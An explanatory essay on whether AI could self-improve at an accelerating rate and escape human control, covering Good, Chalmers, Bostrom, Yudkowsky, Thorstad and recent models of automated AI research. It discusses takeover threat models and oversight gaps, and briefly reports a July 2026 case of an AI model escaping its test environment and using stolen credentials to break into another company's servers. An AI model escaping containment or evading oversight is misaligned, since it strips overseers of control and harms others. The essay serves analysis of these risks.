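# Could strong AI learn at a geometric rate and escape human control? The runaway argument and its critics

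## What a geometric rate of learning means

According to the runaway argument about artificial intelligence (AI), a sufficiently capable AI would gain ability at a compounding rate, by learning or by improving its own design, with each gain making further gains easier. The system would surpass people within months or less, and they would lose the power to correct it or switch it off. The idea dates from the 1960s, when nobody knew how to build such a machine. It is now a practical question because AI companies use their systems for a growing share of the work of building the next ones.

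The phrase "learn at a geometric rate" comes from the film *Terminator 2* (1991). Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, quote the scene: Skynet, a military computer network, goes online on August 4, 1997, "begins to learn at a geometric rate", becomes self-aware on August 29 and sets off a nuclear war. The scene is fiction, not evidence, but it summarizes the whole runaway argument in a story that spans 25 days. It leaves out how long each doubling takes, which is the most important number because geometric growth can be slow. Savings at 2 percent interest also grow geometrically, and they take 35 years to double.

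### The terms

Strong AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Some philosophers have used the term for a machine with a real mind, but the runaway argument does not depend on one. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or more.

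"Far beyond" can describe a wide range of capability. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a range that starts with a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. The upper end is a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in at most a tenth of the time.

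Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea's formal statement to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2001 defined it fairly precisely as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain that authors now apply the term "often inconsistently".

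Definitions of the term vary enough to produce false disagreements. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it "very inclusively" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), covering cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves it for "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Favaro and Clark say this has not happened yet, whereas the process has already begun by Ord's definition. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to Anthropic's much weaker observation that AI was helping to speed up AI research. The inclusive sense is better for examining the argument because it leaves open how much of the work people still do.

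"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. It usually means AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it as ability going to infinity in finite time, which is a far stronger condition. An AI industry that made ten years of progress every calendar year would be an intelligence explosion in the usual sense but not in theirs.

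### Four kinds of growth

Growth is linear when a quantity rises by the same amount each period. It is geometric, or exponential, when the quantity rises by the same factor each period, so its doubling time stays constant. Growth is super-exponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the extreme case, called singular growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the mathematical model reaches infinity in a finite time.

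The table gives each kind the same start, a first doubling that takes two years.

| Kind of growth | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years | about 2,000 years |
| Geometric | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | about 20 years |
| Super-exponential, not singular | 2 years | 1 year | 8 months | 6 months | just under 6 years |
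| Singular | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | just under 4 years |

The two bottom rows look alike at first and then diverge. Growing a millionfold takes about seven years on the super-exponential path but just under four on the singular path. Any larger multiple also takes just under four years on the singular path, because two years plus one year plus half a year and so on never adds up to more than four.

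The singular row is an old toy model that Ord credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed would then double the speed of the digital researchers and halve the wait for the next doubling. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity this way. The model would stop fitting before then, and how long a real process could follow such a curve depends on how short each round of improvement can get.

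Learning has no natural unit, so the claim that an AI learns at a geometric rate has no definite meaning until someone names the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players' strength. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent, and the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

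### Geometric growth under human direction

A constant doubling time is not in itself a runaway. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. If the rate was constant, that is an increase of about 37 billion times. The computing power used for the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year for the past decade, doubling about every six months. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing a given level of ability requires, has improved at least threefold a year over a similar period.

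For most of that time AI contributed little or nothing to these trends. People designed the chips, raised the money and wrote the algorithms, and they could have stopped. Compounding also did not raise the growth rate itself. After sixty years, computing power per dollar was still growing at about the same yearly rate.

AI's ability may not grow exponentially even if the inputs do. Genewein and colleagues combine better chips, larger budgets and better algorithms into a single measure, effective compute, which they conservatively estimate grows tenfold a year. They think ability could respond by growing linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between. Ord also points out that many exponential curves in nature and industry turn out to be the early part of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens as it nears a limit.

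Geometric growth could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster but never accelerated it further, the growth curve would keep its shape but be compressed in time. Society would face a decade of AI progress every year, which Ord considers dangerous in itself. The film's phrase describes only the shape of the growth, not its speed.

### Learning, rewriting and building successors

The phrase also conflates three different processes. The most familiar is a single system learning from data. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and learning from the games. Its design stayed fixed throughout, as Genewein and colleagues note, and it did not get any better at designing game-playing programs.

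The strictest version of a system that rewrites itself is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It may change any part of its own code once it has formally proved that the change is beneficial. Working examples are more limited, such as some AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) that edit the instructions, tools and control code around their language model.

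Such editing may not be recursive. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes changes that vanish when a task ends, changes that carry over into later tasks, and changes to the procedures that generate and judge future changes. A coding agent that revises its own control code and then scores higher has made a lasting improvement, but the process is recursive only if the revision also changes how the agent makes its next revisions.

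The third process is a succession of systems, each helping to build the next. In Ord's notation, AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃. Each successor may be an entirely new model, so the "self" in "self-improvement" is used loosely. Salvaggio (2026) is sceptical in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that any such loop depends on an automated substitute for human judgment, and that a substitute that works for one kind of task may not work for others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the loose usage as harmless because the loop can run through AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, without any program changing its own code.

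One generation can also help the next in several ways. Genewein and colleagues list better code and designs, better training data, and division of labour among many specialised agents, with the savings used to run more agents. They compare these to genetic evolution, culture and cooperation in humans.

The modern runaway argument is mainly about successors, but most research on "self-improvement" studies how a system can improve against a fixed outside standard, typically while people audit the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study this process, which it calls bounded self-refinement. Very few study systems that also change the standard by which they judge improvement. The survey covers only published work, and the most advanced research may well be unpublished inside companies.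 Still, a large number of papers with "self-improving" in the title is poor evidence that a runaway is near.

### From a feedback loop to loss of control

The full argument is that AI contributes to AI research, the contribution compounds, growth accelerates, AI's ability goes far beyond the human level, and humans lose control. Any step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Anthropic's essay sketches three futures that differ in how far this sequence goes. In the first, the trend stalls even though AI has already done a great deal of research work. In the second, the gains keep compounding while people still choose research directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, but even then the essay leaves open whether people stay in control.

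Contributing to AI research is the easiest condition to meet. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and AI can already help to some degree with each. But such feedback loops are ordinary. Computers have long helped engineers design better computers, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably feed back into their own development.

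For AI's contribution to compound, each round of improvements must increase the capacity to make the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that more AI involvement does not establish this. Improving one component does not establish it either. If an AI halves the time engineers spend on a company's billing software, the company benefits, but the next model may not be any better as a result.

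Compounding can also slow down, because the easy discoveries tend to come early. Cunningham and colleagues consider what happens when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, stay fixed. If the pace of new improvements then rises by less than 1 percent, taking every feedback into account, the growth rate falls and the process fizzles out. At exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential. Above 1 percent, the growth rate rises without any increase in outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Handing all the research to AI does not guarantee this acceleration, because new ideas may still become harder to find too quickly.

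Acceleration might stop early or stay narrow. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to turn any such growth into an S-curve well before it reaches infinity, but nobody knows at what level of ability it would level off. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI improves very quickly at the optimisation problems that speed up AI research, while its usefulness across the wider economy grows much more slowly. AI could then be superhuman at designing algorithms without being strong AI.

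The speed at which AI learns does not by itself determine whether humans keep control of it. Chan and colleagues frame control in terms of an oversight gap, the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. Automating the research could widen the gap by producing more output to review and by eroding the hands-on knowledge that lets staff spot errors. It could also narrow the gap, because researchers would have more time to supervise and better monitoring tools, and because AI systems leave far more complete records of their work than people do. Control can also fail without a runaway. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In Kellman and Bahr's account, no AI had built a better one before the break-in.

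## The original argument for an intelligence explosion

The oldest form of the runaway argument covers the middle of that sequence, from a machine that can design machines to one far beyond human ability. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the worry to the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Turing was thinking of machines that learn, but the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with him on early computers, proposed a more specific mechanism in which machines design better machines.

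### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can.
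4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the definition, which also implies that the machine can design something better than itself, since people designed it and it can beat their best design. But an explosion does not "unquestionably" follow. The first three steps imply a better machine, and then perhaps a better one after that, but they don't establish how much better each machine is or how long it takes to build. Suppose the first successor is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the original machine. To reach an explosion, Good must also assume that the gains don't shrink too quickly and that each round is short.

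Good came closest to defending that premise when he suggested that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), gives some of the reasoning. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms appeared only in the last million, so Good guessed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but matching the infant Isaac Newton's would add only a small percentage to that. People could teach the resulting machine how it was made and ask it for a larger and more economical one. These arguments cover only the first step or two past the human level and give no reason to think that the tenth step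 would be as large as the first.

The 1962 essay also uses "unquestionably", but for a milder claim. Good used "explosive" to describe a development far faster than any science had seen before, which does not require growth to infinity. He conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. He also conceded that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested that people could then let it improve itself instead.

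Good left open whether humans would stay in control. In his best-known line, he calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers, including Chalmers and Yudkowsky, often quote the line without this condition.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name, the singularity, and spread it with a 1993 essay. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reports that Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, while Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Only Good's date has passed. A missed date suggests that the forecaster misjudged how hard the first machine is to build, but it has little bearing on what would happen once someone built it.

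### From human level to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that an opponent would have to name the step at which it fails. It has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Chalmers calls this AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

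Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He deliberately keeps the timing loose. The first premise allows centuries, and "soon" means within decades, so even if his argument succeeded completely, it would not establish a takeoff lasting months.

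Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. He argues that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that engineers, who have foresight, could do it faster. The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to grant this premise, but he rejects the wider argument and disputes its growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

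The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers assumes they use an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, since a more faithful copy of a brain is still the same brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible, and today's leading systems come from machine learning. Chalmers finds it implausible that humans happen to sit exactly at a peak of possible intelligence, or at the limit of what humans can build, as a critic could argue.

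The argument depends most on its third premise. Chalmers imagines a chain in which each system creates one that is more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed ratio. If the ratio is 1.1, the chain reaches a hundred times its starting intelligence after 49 generations. For the chain to continue, each increase in intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. Good's version lacks this premise, and the series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent gains is Chalmers's example of how it could fail.

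Chalmers then weakens the thesis to make it easier to defend. It has to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. It also doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. Any ability will do if having more of it brings a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems that have it, and if the abilities people care about rise with it. Programming might be such an ability, with scientific reasoning rising alongside. This version survives the objection that intelligence is many things, but its defenders must also show that the other abilities would keep up, because programming ability could explode while the rest lagged behind.

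The proportionality thesis covers the size of each step but not how long it takes. To argue that the steps would be quick, Chalmers relies on the expectation that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. The speed explosion, the old toy model in which AI designers keep doubling their own speed, is logically separate from an intelligence explosion, but Chalmers shows how the two could combine. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. In theory, both speed and intelligence would then go to infinity within four years. Most of the early gain is in speed. After ten generations, the machines think about a thousand times faster but are only 2.6 times as intelligent. The example assumes that designing a machine requires only thinking, with no waiting for factories or experiments.

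### What one example can support

Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. He expects a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities to produce breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10 percent. His example is Turing, who was only fairly slightly better at design than an average person but produced something very different, since he designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

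Thorstad calls this the observational argument and makes two objections. First, it relies on a single point on the curve, and a favourable one, because researchers in the early days of computing had not yet used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can agree that proportionality held then but deny that it would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Second, the example conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

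Chalmers's weaker version of the thesis answers part of this. It requires only enough rounds to reach superintelligence, and that number depends heavily on the size of each step. A hundredfold gain takes 49 rounds at 10 percent each but seven if each system is twice as intelligent as the last. Chalmers can also speak of design ability instead of intelligence throughout, so that the thesis no longer slides from one to the other. Thorstad anticipates this and argues that it does not save the example, because Turing's computers had no obvious ability to design anything, and the gap between Turing and an average person at designing computers was arguably enormous.

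Thorstad seems right about the evidence, since one case from the 1940s cannot support a claim about dozens of future generations of machines. But that does not show the premise is false, and Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case. He named diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind. Even with them, he thought, a modest gain in intelligence plus a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, which Turing's machines did not, so people can begin to test the thesis by measurement.

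### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turned the argument into a question about rates. In the formula that Thorstad quotes,

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. The formula is close to a definition, so the argument depends on how the two quantities change as the system improves.

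If a system at level 100 does all its own design work, supplies 100 units of effort a year, and needs 10 units for each further point of intelligence, it gains 10 points in the first year. At level 110 it supplies 110 units. If recalcitrance, the effort needed per point, stays constant, the system gains 11 points in the second year and continues to grow 10 percent a year indefinitely. This growth is geometric but rather slow, with intelligence doubling about every seven years.

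If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to the level, a point takes 11 units at level 110 and 12 at level 120. The system applies more effort every year but still gains exactly 10 points. Its growth is linear, so the percentage gain keeps falling even though the system continues to improve itself. If recalcitrance rose any faster, the yearly gains would shrink.

Bostrom's explosive case requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. Suppose raising intelligence by one point takes 10 units of effort at level 100 and only 5 at level 200. Intelligence grows by about 10 percent in the first year, 11 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. If improvement is continuous instead of yearly, intelligence in the model becomes infinite after ten years. With Bostrom's own numbers, this happens after 18 months.

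The argument therefore depends on the claim that recalcitrance would stay low or fall, and Bostrom describes several ways this might happen. Engineers might quickly simplify the first emulated brain, feed a system the whole Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible as ordinary improvements but sees no reason to think they would continue far enough for an explosion. Bostrom also suggests that a single insight might produce superintelligence in one leap, and that a system might progress rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough to apply to its own improvement. Thorstad objects that these last two suggestions restate the conclusion. Saying that one insight might be enough amounts to saying that recalcitrance might be very low, which is the point in dispute. A defender can answer that the scenarios usefully show how an explosion could happen, but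 that reply does not show that one is likely.

Bostrom also argues from history. He supposes that AI has doubled in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with past improvements in hardware and software, while people put in constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before, so the effort needed per unit must have been falling. Once the system supplied its own effort, that effort would rise while the effort needed per unit fell. Growth would then be singular, meaning that capacity would become infinite in a finite time.

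Thorstad disputes both suppositions. He cites an estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so effort was not constant. He also denies that doubling hardware doubles intelligence. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that it has risen strongly for intelligence.

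The first correction weakens the argument less than it appears to. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Effort rose only eighteenfold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If optimization power rose in proportion to the number of transistors, Bostrom's formula would still give super-exponential growth. The second correction weakens the argument more. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then recalcitrance rose eighteenfold along with the effort per doubling, and Thorstad's conclusion follows. As with chess ratings, the answer depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for general intelligence.

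### The evidence from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepts that people have reason to "question Good's unquestionable", and asks how much an intelligence would gain by using its thinking to become better at thinking. He looks for evidence in the one process known to have produced general intelligence. He illustrates the possible answers with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each existing one. When k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

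It doubled that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons came from later decays. With the same k among the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not claim that AI resembles uranium, but the reactor illustrates that the pace of a feedback loop depends on its generation time (how long each trip round the loop takes) as well as on the return from each trip. Bostrom's formula can obscure this point.

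For AI, a k below 1 would mean what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle. This could happen if there were so many possibilities to search that the return on mental effort was only its logarithm. A mind that invested 1,000 units would then get back 3, and reinvesting those would raise the return to just 3.001. With k slightly above 1, AI would gradually speed up the whole economy, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky himself expects k to be well above 1 and the generation time to be short, because an AI could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

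The main evidence against steeply diminishing returns to intelligence comes from fossils. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve, each step in human evolution should have taken much longer than the last. Yudkowsky gives about 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*, and sees no sign in brain size, tools or campfires that the later step was much smaller. Steeply diminishing returns should also have let other species nearly catch up with humans, and none has.

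The human brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though it uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had little value, one would expect mutations that made the brain more efficient to lead to smaller brains that used less energy for the same mental ability. Yudkowsky also infers from this growth that better wiring made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, though he admits that little can be inferred from it about the size of the return.

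Natural selection put roughly constant outside pressure on the brain, and intelligence rose in a straight line or somewhat faster. A self-improving AI would apply that pressure itself, and apply more of it as it improved. It would also be a better designer than natural selection, which is extremely wasteful. By the standard equations, a mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has only a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population, and if it does spread, it takes about 875 generations in a population of half a million. Engineers can adopt an improvement of that size at once. So Yudkowsky argues that if natural selection could produce steady progress from ape to human, engineers should be able to as well, and that progress is unlikely to become much harder just above the human level. Human thinking leaves plenty of room for improvement, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit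 numbers in their heads.

The argument depends on the claim that returns did not diminish, which is hard to establish from fossils. Selection on brains may have intensified as humans came to compete by their wits. If so, stronger selection could have kept progress steady even as further improvements became harder. Yudkowsky concedes that selection almost certainly did intensify, but he replies that a mutation with too small a benefit would rarely spread, so the benefit per mutation cannot have fallen far. He adds that human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains. Another possibility is that humans owe most of their lead to language, which let knowledge build up across generations. A species can cross that threshold only once, and an AI trained on human writing would already be past it. Yudkowsky answers that humans may be barely over the threshold, since they cannot copy skills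 directly from one brain to another as AI systems might, but he admits that growth records can hardly settle the matter.

This is better evidence than the Turing example because it covers millions of years, and Thorstad does not address it. But it has a similar weakness, because every point on the curve is at or below the human level, and the dispute is about what happens above it. Even on Yudkowsky's reading, it may support a weaker conclusion than he wants. A linear relationship between effort and intelligence is what Bostrom calls constant recalcitrance. If effort then rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential, but whether it takes centuries or days depends on the generation time, which cannot be inferred from fossils.

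Chalmers and Yudkowsky both thought Good set the starting point higher than necessary. In their view, a system well short of human intelligence overall could still enter the loop if it was skilled enough at improving AI. Chalmers was not sure such systems would exist. Yudkowsky thought a fast, specialised programming AI might enter the loop even with less general intelligence than a mouse.

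## The argument from automated AI research

Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky mostly pictured a machine that designs its own replacement. The modern argument is about the thousands of researchers a leading AI developer employs. If AI systems could do their jobs, the company could run as many AI researchers as its computers could support. No program would have to rewrite its own code, and the company could hand over the work one task at a time.

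In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described automated AI research as recursive self-improvement with "no sci-fi required". He expected a lab with human-level AI to go from a few hundred researchers and engineers to the equivalent of perhaps 100 million, soon working at more than ten times human speed.

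AI research involves many jobs, some harder to automate than others. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists developing theory, writing code, scaling up small models, finding training data and checking for safety. Coders may soon stop writing code themselves, but it could be some time before an AI can negotiate to acquire a collection of undigitised scientific papers. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, nevertheless estimates at least a 60 percent chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark calls this a reluctant view.

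The most prominent statement of the argument, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), appeared in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Clark also signed it. The idea has support among leading computer scientists and inside the companies concerned. The paper claims only that automating research and development could cause an explosion, and it describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

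### How the loop works

Suppose a company's AI systems can do some of its researchers' tasks. They add to its effective research workforce, which is the human staff plus the extra people who would be needed to do the AI systems' work. The larger workforce finds better methods, such as more efficient training, better data or faster code. These methods let the company get better AI systems from the same chips, and the better systems enlarge the workforce again.

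If a new method halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the company can run twice as many. If it makes training more efficient, the company can train a more capable system on the same chips. Chan and colleagues model both gains the same way, so doubling the quality of the software doubles the effective workforce in either case. They admit that this is "potentially questionable" for gains in capability, because it is unclear how many extra researchers a more capable system is worth. The assumption may even be too cautious, since a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

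Chan and colleagues think this loop could differ from the ordinary one in chip design because AI would do much more of the work. Chip-design software speeds up only part of the process, and people do the rest. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software improvement speeds up a larger share of the research, until at full automation it speeds up all of it.

### Why software comes first

AI could also help design better chips, which Chan and colleagues expect would make an explosion more likely. They focus on software partly because AI systems are rapidly getting better at software research, and partly because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

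Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, go further and assume that hardware stays fixed once AI can do all of the research. They do this to answer sceptics who say that chip production is too slow for an explosion. If software alone could produce one, slow chip production would not prevent it. They don't expect hardware to stay fixed in practice, since companies would presumably keep buying chips.

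Some software improvements also take time to apply. A company can use faster code the same day, but a new training method may require a new training run, and Chan and colleagues note that the largest runs can take three months or more. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added this delay to its forecasting model in August, which lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff.

There are also reasons to expect AI to automate AI research before most other work. The research takes place mainly on computers, and many of its results are easy to measure. AI companies have a strong commercial motive to automate it and more data about their own work than about anyone else's.

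### The size of the workforce

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI reaches expert level and needs about as much computing power to run as it does today. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, each day. On a test of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Because a day's work could take ten times as much computing power or a tenth as much, they give a range from 2 million to 200 million.

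The figure holds only if OpenAI uses all of this capacity for research and leaves none for its customers. It also measures labour, not discoveries. Millions of AI researchers might duplicate one another's work and would have to share limited computing power for experiments.

The assumption about how much computing power the AI systems need matters most. Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems able to do all the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million of them would do only as much as a few thousand human experts, roughly the number that the leading companies already employ. They don't expect the handicap to last, because they estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months. At that pace a thousandfold handicap would take five years to disappear, but they expect progress to be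 considerably faster by then.

They estimate a similar workforce in a different way. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. In early 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that it could probably run hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years, because the computing power used for training grows faster than the computing power needed to run each copy. With 100 times as much computing power for training, a developer gets the best results by making the model ten times bigger and using ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much computing power to run, so the training chips can run ten times as many copies as before.

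Chan and colleagues also estimate that, with research fully automated, even today's pace of efficiency gains would enlarge such a workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A hundredfold gain would take about two years at the slower rate and eight months at the faster one. But part of the fall in price came from better hardware, which would not help a company whose chips stayed the same. The same growth would take a little over three years at Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time.

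All of these figures assume steady geometric growth, without any acceleration.

### From a speed-up to an explosion

Eth and Davidson distinguish the jump in speed when AI takes over the research from any acceleration afterwards. They expect that soon after AI can do all of the research, it will supply orders of magnitude more research labour than people do. As a "ballpark figure", they suggest that software efficiency might then double every month or two instead of every six months. That jump alone would make progress three to six times faster, but the speed-up could happen once and then fade.

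Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson compare the past growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers who produced it, and conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster. If so, the feedback loop in their model would overcome diminishing returns. The first AI systems to fully automate the research could then produce far more advanced ones within months, even on fixed hardware.

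Efficiency is hard to measure. The six-month doubling time is a compromise between two estimates. The estimate for training language models, about eight months, leaves out improvements made after the main training. The estimate for running them, about four months, also counts cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. But Eth and Davidson also cite a study of algorithms in general, in which nearly half of the families had barely become more efficient over several decades.

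Eth and Davidson accept that progress might fizzle out, mainly because computing power for experiments is limited and training runs take a long time. Their forecast applies only if companies keep pursuing their own short-term interests and nobody coordinates a slowdown. They say they are "definitely" wrong about small details and possibly wrong about the broad picture.

The agreement between the main papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share authors and data. Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the September 2026 paper. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a more detailed follow-up to their own report, relies heavily on the same earlier estimates of software progress. Chan and colleagues use newer estimates, but they concede that the models have a track record only for growth of a few percent a year. They also say that productivity gains from AI have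 not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion.

### The AI 2027 scenario and its changing dates

*AI 2027*, a story published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to put dates on this process. In scenarios of this kind, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI becomes good enough at coding and research to automate its own development. Within a few months it is generating its own training data and practice tasks, and it develops a way of learning as efficiently as people do. It can then learn new fields from very little human data, and it can transform the world less than a year after automating its own improvement. In one ending of *AI 2027*, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar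 panels and data centres.

The story's detail is not evidence that events will follow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who leads the project, introduced it as "highly uncertain" and hoped only that it would "rhyme with reality". When the scenario appeared, his median forecast for the intelligence explosion (the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have happened) was already 2028. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that his forecast then moved to the end of 2029 in August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026. Around that time the group forecast superintelligence for 2034.

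In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median forecast for an automated coder back from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines such a coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By August the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

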